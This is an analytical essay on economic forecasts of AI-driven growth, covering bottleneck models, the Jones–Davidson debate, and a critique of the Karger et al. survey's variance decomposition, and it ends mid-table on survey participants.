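The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of AI's part, and *r* measures how well one input can replace the other. If *r* is 1, the inputs are perfect substitutes, so more *X* can make up for any shortage of *Z*. If *r* is below zero, output falls to zero when either input runs out.

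The table shows what happens as AI's input grows and the human input stays the same, with *r* = −1, *a* = 0.5 and both inputs starting at 1.

| AI's part (*X*) | Output (*Y*) | Share of income spent on *X* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 0% |

Unlimited *X* only doubles output. Spread over 25 years, that doubling adds about 2.8 percentage points a year to growth (2^(1/25) = 1.028), after which the boost ends.

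As *X* becomes abundant, its price falls so far that people spend almost nothing on it, and further improvements add little to growth. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”* (2021), a review of Davidson's report, Benjamin Jones gives the example of farming. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine, but agriculture has shrunk from about half of GDP to a couple of per cent. Although computing has improved by more than 30 per cent a year for decades, overall growth has not accelerated.

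The ceiling depends on *r*. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50 per cent, which implies an *r* of about −1.7 in the formula above. Davidson replied that with a standard value of *r*, −0.5, income would rise to four times its starting level. The ceiling also depends on how much work AI can do. Each cell below gives the highest level that output can reach, as a multiple of its starting level, and the extra annual growth if output takes 25 years to reach that level.

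| Weight of the work AI can do | *r* = −0.5 | *r* = −1 | *r* = −1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 (5.7%) | 2 (2.8%) | 1.5 (1.6%) |
| 90% | 100 (20%) | 10 (9.6%) | 3.9 (5.6%) |
| 99% | 10,000 (45%) | 100 (20%) | 15 (11%) |

Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. The value of *r*, which reflects how easily one task can substitute for another, matters just as much, and nobody has measured it for the tasks that AI is about to take over. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites an estimate for capital and labour that would put *r* between −1.5 and −1, but substitution between tasks may be easier or harder than between capital and labour.

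The table also assumes that nobody changes jobs. Suppose half of all workers used to produce *X*, and all of them moved to *Z* when AI took over that work. With *r* = −1, output would then rise fourfold instead of twofold. Not every programmer can become a nurse, so the real gain would probably be between twofold and fourfold.

Output can grow very fast for a while even if its ceiling is low. In the GATE model, Potlogea and Ho set *r* at −0.65 and find that world growth may exceed 20 per cent a year when AI can do only 30 per cent of tasks. In the two-input formula, unlimited output of 30 per cent of the work raises total output by about 73 per cent, equal to three years of growth at 20 per cent. The boom lasts longer only if AI keeps taking over new tasks, as it does in GATE. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that their model omits robotics and the slow spread of technology, so it is of little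 use for predicting how soon such a boom would start.

### When machines can do every task

The ceiling exists because the supply of *Z* is fixed. If machines can do that work too, doubling the number of machines doubles both inputs, and output doubles whatever the value of *r*. Human labour drops out of the calculation, and output is proportional to capital:

*Y* = *AK*

*K* is the stock of capital, which now includes robots and the computers that run AI. *A* is the yearly output per unit of capital. If owners reinvest a share *s* of output, and a share *d* of the capital wears out each year, the economy grows at the rate *sA* − *d*.

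This growth can continue indefinitely, but it isn't necessarily fast. If capital produces a third of its own value each year, owners reinvest a fifth of output, and 5 per cent of the capital wears out, growth is 0.2 × 0.33 − 0.05, or about 1.7 per cent a year. If a robot costs $50,000 and does $50,000 of work a year, *A* is 1, and reinvesting 35 per cent of output is enough for 30 per cent growth, provided robots wear out no faster than other capital. Even with full automation, the growth rate depends on how cheap the machines are and how long they last.

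Growth can also speed up over time if AI does research, because new ideas raise *A*. One economist in the survey expected AI to have a moderate effect in every scenario except faster scientific discovery, which they called "a game changer".

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), thinks such models depend too heavily on their assumptions about returns. Growth eventually fades if doubling all the machines and AI workers slightly less than doubles output, but accelerates without limit if it more than doubles output. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that better ideas from extra research can make up for a large shortfall. In their model, growth still accelerates if doubling the machines raises output by only a little over 60 per cent.

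Hammond doubts that research will keep producing gains at that rate. He cites a finding that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that time to keep growth constant. But that requires research effort to grow by only 5.5 per cent a year. The number of human researchers is hard to increase that fast over the long run, while the number of copies of an AI researcher could grow much faster. Falling research productivity is therefore a weaker objection to AI-driven growth than to growth driven by people, unless productivity falls much faster when AI does the research.

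Adding more machines also doesn't improve some things. Benjamin Jones points out that more self-driving cars don't get anyone to their destination sooner and may cause traffic jams. Making travel a thousand times faster would require a new kind of vehicle, and inventing one would take time because it requires experiments. An AI physicist that needs a bigger particle collider to test a theory would still have to wait for it to be built.

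### No rich country has grown this fast

Some economists in the survey doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. Benjamin Jones made a more detailed version of this argument in 2021. He declined to name a probability but called 30 per cent growth very unlikely.

Davidson's report argued that growth rose tenfold in the past, from 0.3 to 3 per cent, so a second tenfold rise would have some precedent. Jones objected that the ratio depends on the starting point. If early growth was 0.03 per cent, the rise was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the rise was infinite. In Jones's view, history reliably shows only that growth can increase by about three percentage points.

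Davidson agreed that the ratio was sensitive and said this made the argument less persuasive. But he imagined two economists in the year 1600, when growth had risen from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent. One thinks another tenfold rise is possible. The other replies that history only shows that growth can increase by about 0.3 points, and that 3 per cent growth would be crazy. The first economist would have been right, since growth did later rise to about 3 per cent.

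Davidson's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks the lack of precedent rules out explosive growth. It is weaker as evidence for explosive growth, because Davidson chose a date just before growth took off. An economist who predicted a similar takeoff in 1900 would have been wrong for more than a century.

They also disagreed about how to picture 30 per cent growth. Jones noted that 25 years of it would make people about 1,000 times richer (the exact figure is closer to 700), whereas average US income today is only about 100 times what a person needs to avoid starvation. Davidson answered that much of humanity's early progress went into feeding more people instead of making each person richer. He preferred to compare ten years of 30 per cent growth with the past century of 3 per cent growth, which is still extreme but easier to imagine.

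Davidson also suggested a way the world could become very rich without inventing much. Some people already consume more than $1 million of goods and services a year, while world output is about $10,000 per person. If AI let everyone consume that much, output per person would rise a hundredfold. Achieving that in 18 years would take growth of about 30 per cent a year.

Jones replied that this would be catch-up growth, which has different causes. Most countries are far behind the richest ones because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and it isn't clear how AI would fix those. Davidson thought AI could at least fix a shortage of skills. Skilled people who move to poor countries usually earn nearly as much there as in rich ones, which suggests that more skilled labour would raise incomes a lot.

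Davidson's claim that this path needs little new infrastructure seems too optimistic, though. A millionaire's spending includes large houses, flights and personal staff. Giving eight billion people the same would take an enormous amount of building, and even with AI, there would not be room for everyone to have a house on the same beach. But the example does show that people would still have things to want at a hundred times today's output, which partly answers the argument that demand would run out first.

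Jones and Davidson were closer to agreement by the end of the exchange. Jones said that 30 per cent growth seemed more plausible for a limited period, such as a decade, than as a sustained rate, which would multiply income by 250 billion in a century. Davidson agreed that a boom is less plausible the longer it lasts.

### Slow adoption

The historical case for slow adoption rests mainly on electricity. One economist in the survey wrote that the median manufacturing company took 50 years to switch to it. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) quotes the economic historian Paul David, who called the factory built around the electric dynamo "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". Economists expect AI adoption to be similarly slow because companies will have to redesign how they work, retrain staff and satisfy regulators before they see much benefit.

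Slower adoption lowers the growth rate even if the final gain is the same. A technology that doubles output adds 7.2 percentage points to annual growth if it spreads over 10 years, 2.8 points if it spreads over 25, and 1.7 points if it spreads over 40.

Unlike electricity, AI might help people redesign a factory. Davidson described AI experts that learn a trade from online materials and that companies can then copy as many times as they like. These AI experts could guide human workers in real time, or do most of a lawyer's work while a qualified person signs off on it. Some economists in the survey also expected AI to spread faster than earlier technologies, partly because most companies can rent it over the internet, so only the providers have to build the expensive infrastructure.

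The reply is strongest for the rapid scenario, in which AI can manage a company. New companies built around such systems would have nothing to reorganise, and older companies would have to adapt or lose customers. But lack of skill is only one cause of delay. A hospital that knows how to use an AI doctor may still have to wait for a regulator, an insurer and its own staff to agree, even if AI can write the application in minutes.

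A fifty-year delay like the one for electricity seems too long for AI that can do most work. A delay of five or ten years is easy to believe, and it would keep growth close to trend up to 2030.

### Power stations, chips and building time

One economist forecast that GDP growth up to 2030 wouldn't change much because "power plants and robots need to be built first". Others pointed to chip shortages and the years it takes to build data centres.

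Very fast growth makes this problem worse. If an economy grows by 30 per cent a year and a power station takes five years to build, the economy will be 3.7 times as large when the station is finished as when construction began. Builders would have to plan for that growth well before it happened, and lenders would have to believe their forecasts. One bullish economist expected natural resources, politics and people's capacity to consume to limit sustainable growth to around 20 per cent.

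The usual reply is that high profits would pay for faster building. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and much of that would go to the owners of AI that could do all their work. For this reason, the best level of AI investment for 2025 in the GATE model was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. When Potlogea and Ho allowed for investors' uncertainty and for AI companies capturing only part of the benefits, the best level was still 15 per cent of world output.

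Actual investment has been far below that level. Potlogea and Ho see this as a sign that the world may be investing too little, but admit that investors may be accounting for something the model omits. One plausible omission is the time that building takes. Money can attract more builders and chip engineers, but spending a quarter of the world's output on data centres in one year would mostly drive up the price of the few that builders could finish.

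Construction could easily delay a boom by several years, but it doesn't explain why growth should still be 3.5 per cent in the late 2040s, about fifteen years after AI reaches the level of the rapid scenario, unless permits or materials remain scarce throughout.

### Ageing, conflict, regulation and people leaving work

Many economists expected other trends to cancel out part of AI's contribution to growth. They named an ageing population, falling immigration, trade wars, climate change and political instability. One thought AI would add about two percentage points to growth by 2030 but would have to offset several of these pressures.

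Such headwinds are large enough to hide a modest gain from AI. Official projections for the late 2040s, which take ageing into account, put growth about one percentage point below its recent rate of 2.4 per cent. If AI added one point, growth would therefore look unchanged, whereas a ten-point gain would make the headwind hardly matter. Ageing also matters less as AI becomes more capable, because an economy in which machines can do most jobs needs fewer people of working age.

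The same is true of the mass exit from work that some respondents feared. In the two-input formula, such an exit reduces output only if people leave jobs that AI cannot do as well as they can, for example if nurses retire early because their investments have grown.

Weak demand could also limit growth. An economist with a low forecast argued that GDP can rise only if demand rises with it, and that AI will concentrate income among people who spend less of it. Hammond considers such shortfalls temporary, since governments and central banks can support spending. But he thinks consumption has limits, because even the richest person has only 24 hours a day to enjoy things. This limits growth only if people no longer want either more things or better ones. Davidson's example of something better was a treatment that let people live for more than 1,000 years, for which they would presumably pay a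 great deal.

Regulation and political resistance are harder to dismiss, because they could become stronger as AI improves. Benjamin Jones expects pilots, doctors, lawyers and the owners of old equipment to try to block whatever makes them redundant. Governments already struggle with displaced workers at ordinary growth rates, and most people live in countries that have not adopted technologies that other countries have had for decades.

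Davidson accepts that politics could cause significant delays but doubts that it could prevent explosive growth permanently. If a single region let AI and robots run its economy, its output would grow very quickly, and others would either copy it or end up as a small part of the world economy. But the region would need chips, energy and raw materials, which more cautious regions might refuse to sell. The surveys also asked about US growth by a certain date, so a boom that began elsewhere would not make the forecasts wrong unless the United States joined it by then.

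The risk of catastrophe is a reason to expect a wide range of outcomes, but it does not support a forecast of steady growth at 3.5 per cent.

### Gains that GDP does not record

An economist can forecast low growth and still expect AI to bring large gains in human welfare. One economist pointed out that many uses of ChatGPT are free and so add nothing to GDP. If AI makes medical diagnoses much cheaper, that industry may even shrink in dollar terms while patients get better care.

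Real GDP records part of such a gain because statisticians adjust for prices. If the price of a diagnosis falls by 99 per cent and people get ten times as many, statisticians count a tenfold increase in diagnoses. But the weight of diagnoses in total growth depends on how much people spend on them, and that spending has fallen by 90 per cent. Further improvements then add little to measured growth, as in the bottleneck formula, and improvements to a free service add nothing.

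GDP could also overstate how much people benefit from growth. Davidson distinguishes between what people consume and what AI systems and robots consume, and thinks the second could grow by 30 per cent a year for longer. An economy of machines building machines for each other might grow explosively with little benefit to anyone. Karger and colleagues found related doubts among the respondents with the highest growth forecasts. Some asked whether output in outer space would count as American, or whether the United States would still exist.

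The limits of GDP as a measure explain why two people who expect the same future might forecast different growth rates, but they don't imply that AI's effects will be small. They probably account for only a small part of the gap between 3.5 and 30 per cent growth, because a world with thirty times as many robots, factories and power stations would have a much higher GDP even if statisticians missed every free service.

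### Why models disagree

Published models give answers that range from almost no effect to infinite income, mainly because they start from different premises.

Acemoglu reached his estimate of 0.07 extra points of TFP growth a year by multiplying the share of the economy that AI will affect by the average cost saving. For example, if AI takes over tasks that make up 5 per cent of the economy's costs and makes them 15 per cent cheaper, total productivity rises by 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.75 per cent, which is less than a tenth of a point a year over a decade. The effect on GDP is somewhat larger because companies also invest more. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses the midpoint of his GDP estimates, 1.25 per cent in total, or 0.12 per cent a year.

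Acemoglu denies the starting point of these arguments, that AI will soon do a large share of valuable work reliably and cheaply, so his estimate doesn't depend on strong bottlenecks. According to Karger and colleagues, he finds that most tasks now exposed to AI are either low in value or can't yet be automated reliably. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his numbers and got about 0.7 points a year, ten times his estimate. Their calculation used estimates of what GPT-4, a model from 2023, could do with additional software. AI has advanced a long way since then, so neither figure is a good guide to growth in the rapid scenario.

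Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, by contrast, review models in which AI can automate both production and research. More output pays for more machines, the machines produce more ideas, and the ideas raise output again, so growth can accelerate every year. The bottleneck argument assumes that some essential task will always need a person. These models assume that AI can do every essential task, and if it can, the bottleneck no longer limits growth. The models describe what would follow from full automation but don't predict when it will happen.

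Charles Jones takes a position between these two. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), he rejects the argument from precedent and considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, even though US growth has been steady for so long. But he expects essential tasks that resist automation, which he calls "weak links", to slow the acceleration. People today have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as people did in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive. In the working-paper version, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Timothy Taylor, in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), finds this a strong reason to expect modest effects in the medium term, even if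 AI improves very quickly.

Jones and Christopher Tonetti have tried to quantify this view. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit of automating a task therefore comes later, as the task improves at the machines' faster rate. If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 per cent of their TFP growth up to 2023. The two economists asked ChatGPT which tasks companies automated in which year, a step they call "heroic".

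When they simulate the future, automation produces ideas, and the ideas lead to more automation. If this continues at the pace of the whole economy since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did, income becomes infinite around 2060. (A summary of their talk at Princeton (2026) adds that automation can also spread capital thinly over more tasks, which helps to explain why the acceleration is slow at first.)

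| Model | Result | Premise it denies |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points of extra TFP growth a year for ten years | AI will soon do much valuable work cheaply |
| Trammell and Korinek | Growth accelerates without limit under full automation | Some essential task will always need people |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pace | 2.5% growth by 2075 | Automating most tasks is enough for very fast growth |
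| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry pace | Infinite income around 2060 | Automation will continue at its historical pace |

The last two rows come from the same model with different speeds of automation. AI might change that speed, so the model is poor support for a confident forecast of slow growth. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth in the fastest version reaches 13 per cent by 2040, but forecasts at least 30 per cent by then on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume.

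Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary, and their results have changed between drafts. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) quotes an earlier version in which output was 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

### If AI surpasses people at physical work too

The rapid scenario includes robots that can do household repairs and run factories, so it removes much of the support for a forecast of modest growth. Ageing matters far less when robots can care for the old and replace retired builders. History is also a weaker guide, because every economy on record has needed people for production.

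The bottleneck argument still holds in a narrower form, because people will keep doing some work that customers want, or the law requires, a human to do. Hammond points out that machines can already pour coffee, yet a barista in Washington earned $17.47 an hour in 2023, because people who can afford it like to be served by a person. One superforecaster listed artists, politicians and judges among the jobs that would remain, and guessed that about 10 per cent of people would still do such work in 2050, with perhaps another 15 per cent in jobs that do not exist yet.

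Even a small amount of work that still needs humans can limit growth. If human work kept a weight of one quarter, and *r* were −1, unlimited output of everything else would raise total output fourfold. Spread over 25 years, that is growth of 5.7 per cent a year, close to the AI experts' median forecast for the rapid scenario. If human work had a weight of 1 per cent, the same calculation would give 20 per cent a year. If people treated a robot barista as a good substitute for a human one, *r* would be above zero and total output would have no ceiling.

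Laws and political resistance would still be constraints, and might well become stronger as more people lost their jobs. Building and experiments would also still take time, at least at first. The first capable robots would have to be made in factories built by people and run on power from existing grids. A forecast of 3.3 per cent growth for the years to 2030 is therefore easy to defend, even with very capable AI, but a forecast of 3.5 per cent for the late 2040s is harder to defend, because robots would by then have had well over a decade to build more robots. For growth to stay that low, governments would have to restrict robots for most of that time, people would have to keep a strong preference for human work, or some input such as land or energy would have to remain scarce.

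## Whether the disagreement is about AI or about economics

Someone who forecasts 3 per cent growth and someone who forecasts 30 per cent may disagree about how capable AI will become, or about what capable AI does to an economy. In October 2025 Cunningham compared published forecasts and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". But five months later, Karger and colleagues concluded from their survey that forecasts differ mainly because forecasters disagree about AI's economic effects, and hardly at all because they expect AI to improve at different speeds.

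### Published forecasts assume different AI

Cunningham considered three economic questions that might explain the spread of forecasts: how much AI affects the economy today, how fast companies will adopt it, and how easily its services can replace human ones. All three seemed to matter less than the future pace of AI progress.

The economist Anton Korinek co-wrote two of the forecasts in the collection. In 2023, Korinek, Baily and Brynjolfsson assumed that AI would make cognitive workers 30 per cent more productive, and calculated that this would raise annual growth by up to 2.8 percentage points. In 2024, Korinek and Donghyun Suh assumed that AI would be able to do all work within twenty years, and calculated growth of about 18 per cent a year. Korinek's economics may have changed a little between the papers, but his assumptions about AI changed far more.

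The low forecasts mostly assume AI like that of 2023 or 2024. Acemoglu assumed that 20 per cent of tasks are exposed to AI and that companies would find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of those within ten years, which is 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Automating a task saves 27 per cent of its labour costs, and labour makes up 57 per cent of total costs, so productivity rises by 0.046 × 0.27 × 0.57, or 0.7 per cent over the ten years. An IMF estimate for Europe uses almost the same three percentages. Goldman Sachs, which forecasts 1.5 extra percentage points a year, assumed that AI could do tasks only up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty, and left out outdoor and physical jobs.

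Cunningham also points out that most economists model AI as a one-time shock: it takes over a fixed set of tasks, and the boost to growth then ends. In the Penn Wharton Budget Model's forecast, for example, AI's contribution to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032. AI makes GDP nearly 3 per cent higher by 2055 and 3.7 per cent higher by 2075, so it adds less than 0.04 points a year over those last twenty years. A forecaster who expects AI to keep taking over new tasks would not predict this decline.

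*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* explains the disagreement the same way Cunningham does: AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn almost any intellectual task a person can do, while most economists do not.

This evidence is limited, though, because comparing models built on different assumptions about AI will naturally show that the assumptions differ. The comparison can't show what Acemoglu would forecast for an economy with full automation. Some of the numbers also aren't anyone's prediction. Ege Erdil, lead author of the Epoch AI model that gives 30 per cent growth, does not expect the US to grow that fast over the next ten years.

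The choice of economic model matters too. If AI took over every task in the economy, with the same 27 per cent saving, Acemoglu's formula would give a productivity gain of about 15 per cent over ten years, or 1.4 points a year. That is twenty times the original estimate but still far below 18 or 30 per cent. Reaching those figures requires much cheaper machines, owners who keep reinvesting in more of them, or AI that speeds up research, and the formula leaves out the last two. Coey thinks the disagreement is mostly about economics, and attributes it largely to economists' belief in production bottlenecks.

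### Splitting the variance into four parts

Karger and colleagues gave everyone the same three descriptions of AI, which makes it possible to separate views about AI from views about its effects. They then measured how much each kind of view contributes to the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of the growth forecasts.

They started from the normal curves fitted to each economist's all-things-considered and rapid forecasts. They had no such curves for the slow and moderate scenarios, so they merged these two and worked out the combined scenario's mean and variance from the other answers. For instance, an economist who expects 2.5 per cent growth overall, and gives a 14 per cent chance to a rapid scenario with 3.3 per cent growth, must expect (2.5 − 0.14 × 3.3) / 0.86, or about 2.4 per cent, in the combined scenario.

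The next step was to pool the curves. The pooled forecast works like a draw in three stages: pick a scenario according to the panel's average probabilities, pick an economist, and pick a growth rate from that economist's curve for that scenario. (Economists who think a scenario likelier have a greater chance of being picked for it.) The results of such draws vary for four reasons:

| Source of variation | What it measures | Share of variance, growth to 2030 |
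|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about effects | How unsure each economist is about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about effects | How much economists' expected growth differs within the same scenario | 16.1% |
| Uncertainty about AI progress | How much growth varies because each economist is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about AI progress | How much it varies because economists give the scenarios different probabilities | 0.3% |

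Disagreement about effects is therefore more than fifty times as large as disagreement about AI progress. For the late 2040s, the shares are 19.4 per cent for effects and 0.3 per cent for AI progress. The AI experts' answers follow the same pattern, with shares of 14.3 and 0.5 per cent for the years to 2030 and 31.1 and 0.4 per cent for the late 2040s.

About 84 per cent of the variance would remain if every economist on the panel held the same views, because it comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between them. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *We are driving in the fog* that Korinek has described the situation in similar terms.

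Differences between scenarios account for 5.2 per cent of the variance, and nearly all of that comes from economists' own uncertainty about which scenario will happen. A summary quoted by Marginal Revolution wrongly attributed the 5.2 per cent to disagreement about AI capabilities.

The study's abstract also slightly overstates the case when it says that experts disagree mainly about the effects of "highly capable AI systems". Of the 16.1 per cent, 10.5 points come from the merged slow and moderate scenario, where differing views on ageing or trade wars also count, and only 5.6 come from the rapid scenario. The rapid scenario contributes less partly because economists think it unlikely. Their expected growth rates vary more within it, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.5 in the merged scenario.

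### Why AI progress counts for so little

A short calculation reproduces the 5 per cent. If a scenario has probability *p* and adds *d* points to growth, uncertainty about whether it happens creates a variance of

*p*(1 − *p*)*d*²

Economists give rapid AI progress a 14 per cent chance and expect it to add about one percentage point to growth (3.3 per cent instead of an average of 2.33 per cent in the other two scenarios). The variance due to whether progress is rapid is therefore 0.14 × 0.86 × 0.97², or about 0.11. This is 5 per cent of the total variance, which is 2.23 (the square of the reported standard deviation of 1.494).

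Economists disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is, with the middle half of their probabilities running from 7 to 20 per cent. But if rapid progress adds only one percentage point to growth, moving from the bottom to the top of that range raises expected growth by just 0.13 points. Their disagreement about AI barely affects their growth forecasts because they expect even rapid progress to add little to growth.

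The result changes completely for a panel that expects rapid AI progress to add more growth. The first row below is close to the actual survey, and the other rows are hypothetical. They keep the economists' probabilities and their spread of opinion within each scenario, and change only how much growth rapid progress adds.

| Growth added by rapid progress | Variance between scenarios | Disagreement about AI progress | Disagreement about effects |
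|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5% | 0.3% | 16% |
| 5 points | 59% | 3% | 7% |
| 10 points | 85% | 5% | 3% |
| 20 points | 96% | 5% | 0.7% |

Disagreement about AI progress becomes the larger of the two somewhere between seven and eight points. This assumes everything else stays the same, but people who expected 20 extra points would probably be less sure of their forecasts and disagree more. Still, 20 points is not an absurd number to try, since growth in Potlogea and Ho's model can pass 20 per cent.

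Karger and colleagues' own worked example shows the same reversal. One imaginary forecaster gives rapid progress a 40 per cent chance and expects it to bring 8 per cent growth, while another gives it a 10 per cent chance and expects 6 per cent growth. Otherwise, both expect growth of at most a little over 2 per cent. The difference between scenarios accounts for 89 per cent of the variance. Disagreement about AI progress accounts for 11 per cent, and disagreement about its effects for 3 per cent.

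The survey's 0.3 per cent therefore describes people who expect rapid AI progress to add about a percentage point to growth. It does not by itself explain why AI-focused forecasters expect so much more.

### Both camps in one panel

Explaining that distance would require a survey that includes both camps. Suppose half of a panel answers like the economists, and the other half consists of AI-focused forecasters who expect rapid progress to add 20 points. If both halves give rapid progress a 14 per cent chance, they disagree only about its effects. If the AI-focused half gives it a 70 per cent chance instead, disagreement about AI progress contributes a variance of about 22 and disagreement about effects contributes about 21, so Cunningham would be half right, as would Karger and colleagues.

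Surveys of AI specialists support Karger and colleagues' view that the disagreement is more about AI's economic effects than about how fast AI will progress. Compared with economists, the AI experts and the computer scientists on the monthly LEAP panel expected rapid AI progress to produce more growth, but neither group thought such progress was much more likely. Besiroglu and Clancy also disagreed widely about explosive growth, even though they assumed the same AI.

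But they acknowledge that their sample and scenarios may miss the people with the most extreme views about AI progress. Their method may also have excluded some people with such views who did take part. If a respondent's rapid forecast is far from their overall forecast, the calculation can give the merged slow and moderate scenario a negative variance, which is impossible. They left such answers out, which removed 7 per cent of the economists' answers and 22 per cent of the AI experts' answers on growth to 2030.

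Some of those answers were probably muddled, but a consistent forecaster can fail the same test. For example, a forecaster might see an 8 per cent chance of rapid progress with 20 per cent growth, and otherwise expect growth of about 2.5 per cent, with a normal range of 1 to 4. Her overall percentiles are roughly 1.1, 2.6 and 4.9 per cent, and a normal curve fitted to them has a variance of about 2.2. But the gap between her scenarios alone creates a variance of 0.08 × 0.92 × 17.5², or more than 22. The analysis would exclude her because AI progress matters so much to her forecast.

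The 10 per cent cap on growth works in the same direction. Neither step is likely to change the result for economists, few of whom gave such forecasts. For the AI experts, the true share of variance due to AI progress could be well above the reported 4 to 6 per cent.

### Economists who think rapid progress is likelier

If views about AI progress drove growth forecasts, economists who consider rapid progress likely should forecast much higher growth. To test this, Karger and colleagues split all their respondents into two groups at the median probability they assigned to rapid progress. The table shows the economists' median growth forecasts in each group.

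| Forecast | Lower chance of rapid progress | Higher chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2030, all things considered | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| 2025–2030, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| 2045–2050, all things considered | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| 2045–2050, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 4.0% |

The overall forecasts differ by only 0.4 or 0.5 percentage points, and the ranges overlap heavily. For the years to 2030, the middle half of the first group forecast 2.0 to 2.9 per cent, and the middle half of the second forecast 2.0 to 3.0 per cent.

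Still, the difference in growth forecasts is larger than the probabilities alone would produce. If one group thought rapid progress was 15 percentage points more likely and expected it to add one point to growth, its forecast would be only 0.15 points higher. Economists who expect faster AI may be more optimistic about growth in general. For the late 2040s, they also expect more growth *within* the rapid scenario, perhaps because they imagine stronger AI when they read the same description. With only about thirty economists in each group, these differences could also be due to chance. Among the general public, by contrast, people who thought rapid progress was more likely forecast slower growth to 2030, at 2.2 per cent instead of 2.5.

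LEAP's economists expected faster AI progress than those in the longer study, giving the slow scenario a median probability of 25 per cent instead of 40. But they did not expect rapid progress to bring more growth by 2030 than the other group did.

### What the scenarios leave open

Two economists can read the same scenario and imagine different AI. If one pictures both the software and the robots of the rapid scenario and the other pictures only the software, part of the gap between their growth forecasts will come from that difference. The calculation counts the whole gap as disagreement about AI's economic effects. The same happens if one imagines AI that barely qualifies as "rapid" and the other imagines AI far more capable than that.

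Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect. In the written explanations, respondents who departed from the scenario mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. This is a reasonable defence of the result within the panel, since a shared assumption doesn't create disagreement. But it makes the panel harder to compare with outsiders, because if many economists assumed weaker robots, they were forecasting an economy with more bottlenecks than the scenario describes.

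Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some disagreement about AI. A quarter of economists gave the slow scenario a chance of 16.8 per cent or less, and a quarter gave it 60 per cent or more. The economists expect growth to be 0.6 points higher with moderate progress than with slow progress. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that keeping the two scenarios apart would move one or two per cent of the variance from "effects" to "AI progress". That is several times the reported 0.3 per cent but far below 16 per cent.

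The forecasts for the late 2040s have a bigger problem, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. An economist who expects progress to stop in 2030 and one who expects it to continue for another twenty years can agree completely about the scenarios and still forecast very different growth. Some of the AI experts' 31.1 per cent for that period probably reflects such differences. The ranking for growth to 2030 would change only if about half of the disagreement about effects were really disagreement about AI, which seems unlikely. A change in the ranking for the 2040s is quite possible.

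### What each explanation predicts

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces forecasts of 0.1 to 30 extra percentage points of growth to three assumptions and argues that each leads to predictions people can already test. Cunningham's explanation and the survey's also lead to different predictions.

If the disagreement is about AI, forecasts should converge as people see what AI can do, with economists raising their growth forecasts soon after AI reaches the level of the rapid scenario, even before GDP changes. If the disagreement is about economics, economists would accept that AI had become very capable and still forecast growth of 3 or 4 per cent. The two camps would then keep disagreeing until there was clear evidence from adoption, investment and output.

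Forecasts of economic growth have changed much less than forecasts of AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* reports that in 2020 the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the first general AI system in 2062. By April 2026, the median was 2032. Professional forecasters' median forecast for US growth over the next ten years was the same in early 2026 as a year earlier. This fits the survey's explanation better than Cunningham's, but only loosely, because the Metaculus forecasters are not the people who forecast GDP, and many economists may never have shared the site's view of AI.

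Economists might also raise their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario itself once they have worked with systems like those it describes. This revision would appear in a variance calculation as a change of mind about economics, even though progress in AI had caused it. It would suggest that some economists read the description in 2025 without fully picturing such an economy.

A stall in AI progress would not help decide between the explanations. AI-focused forecasters would lower their growth forecasts and economists would keep theirs near trend, so the gap would close under either explanation.

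## How far the surveys can be trusted

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts to collect growth forecasts, but only 147 (3 per cent) finished the survey: 90 economists, 30 employees of AI companies and 27 policy researchers. A final eligibility check then removed 26 of the 147, including 21 economists. The completion rate was much higher among superforecasters, at 70 per cent (38 of 54).

### Who took part

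The economists who took part were less senior and more European than those the research team invited.

| Economists | Everyone invited | Final sample |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20 years' experience | 57% | 26% |
| Based in North America | 55% | 35% |
| Based in Europe | 41% | 60% |
| At least one article in a top-five journal | 56% | 37% |
| More than 10,000 citations | 26% | 10% |
| From the "well-known" group | 11% | 3% |
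| From the group working on AI | 22% | 35% |

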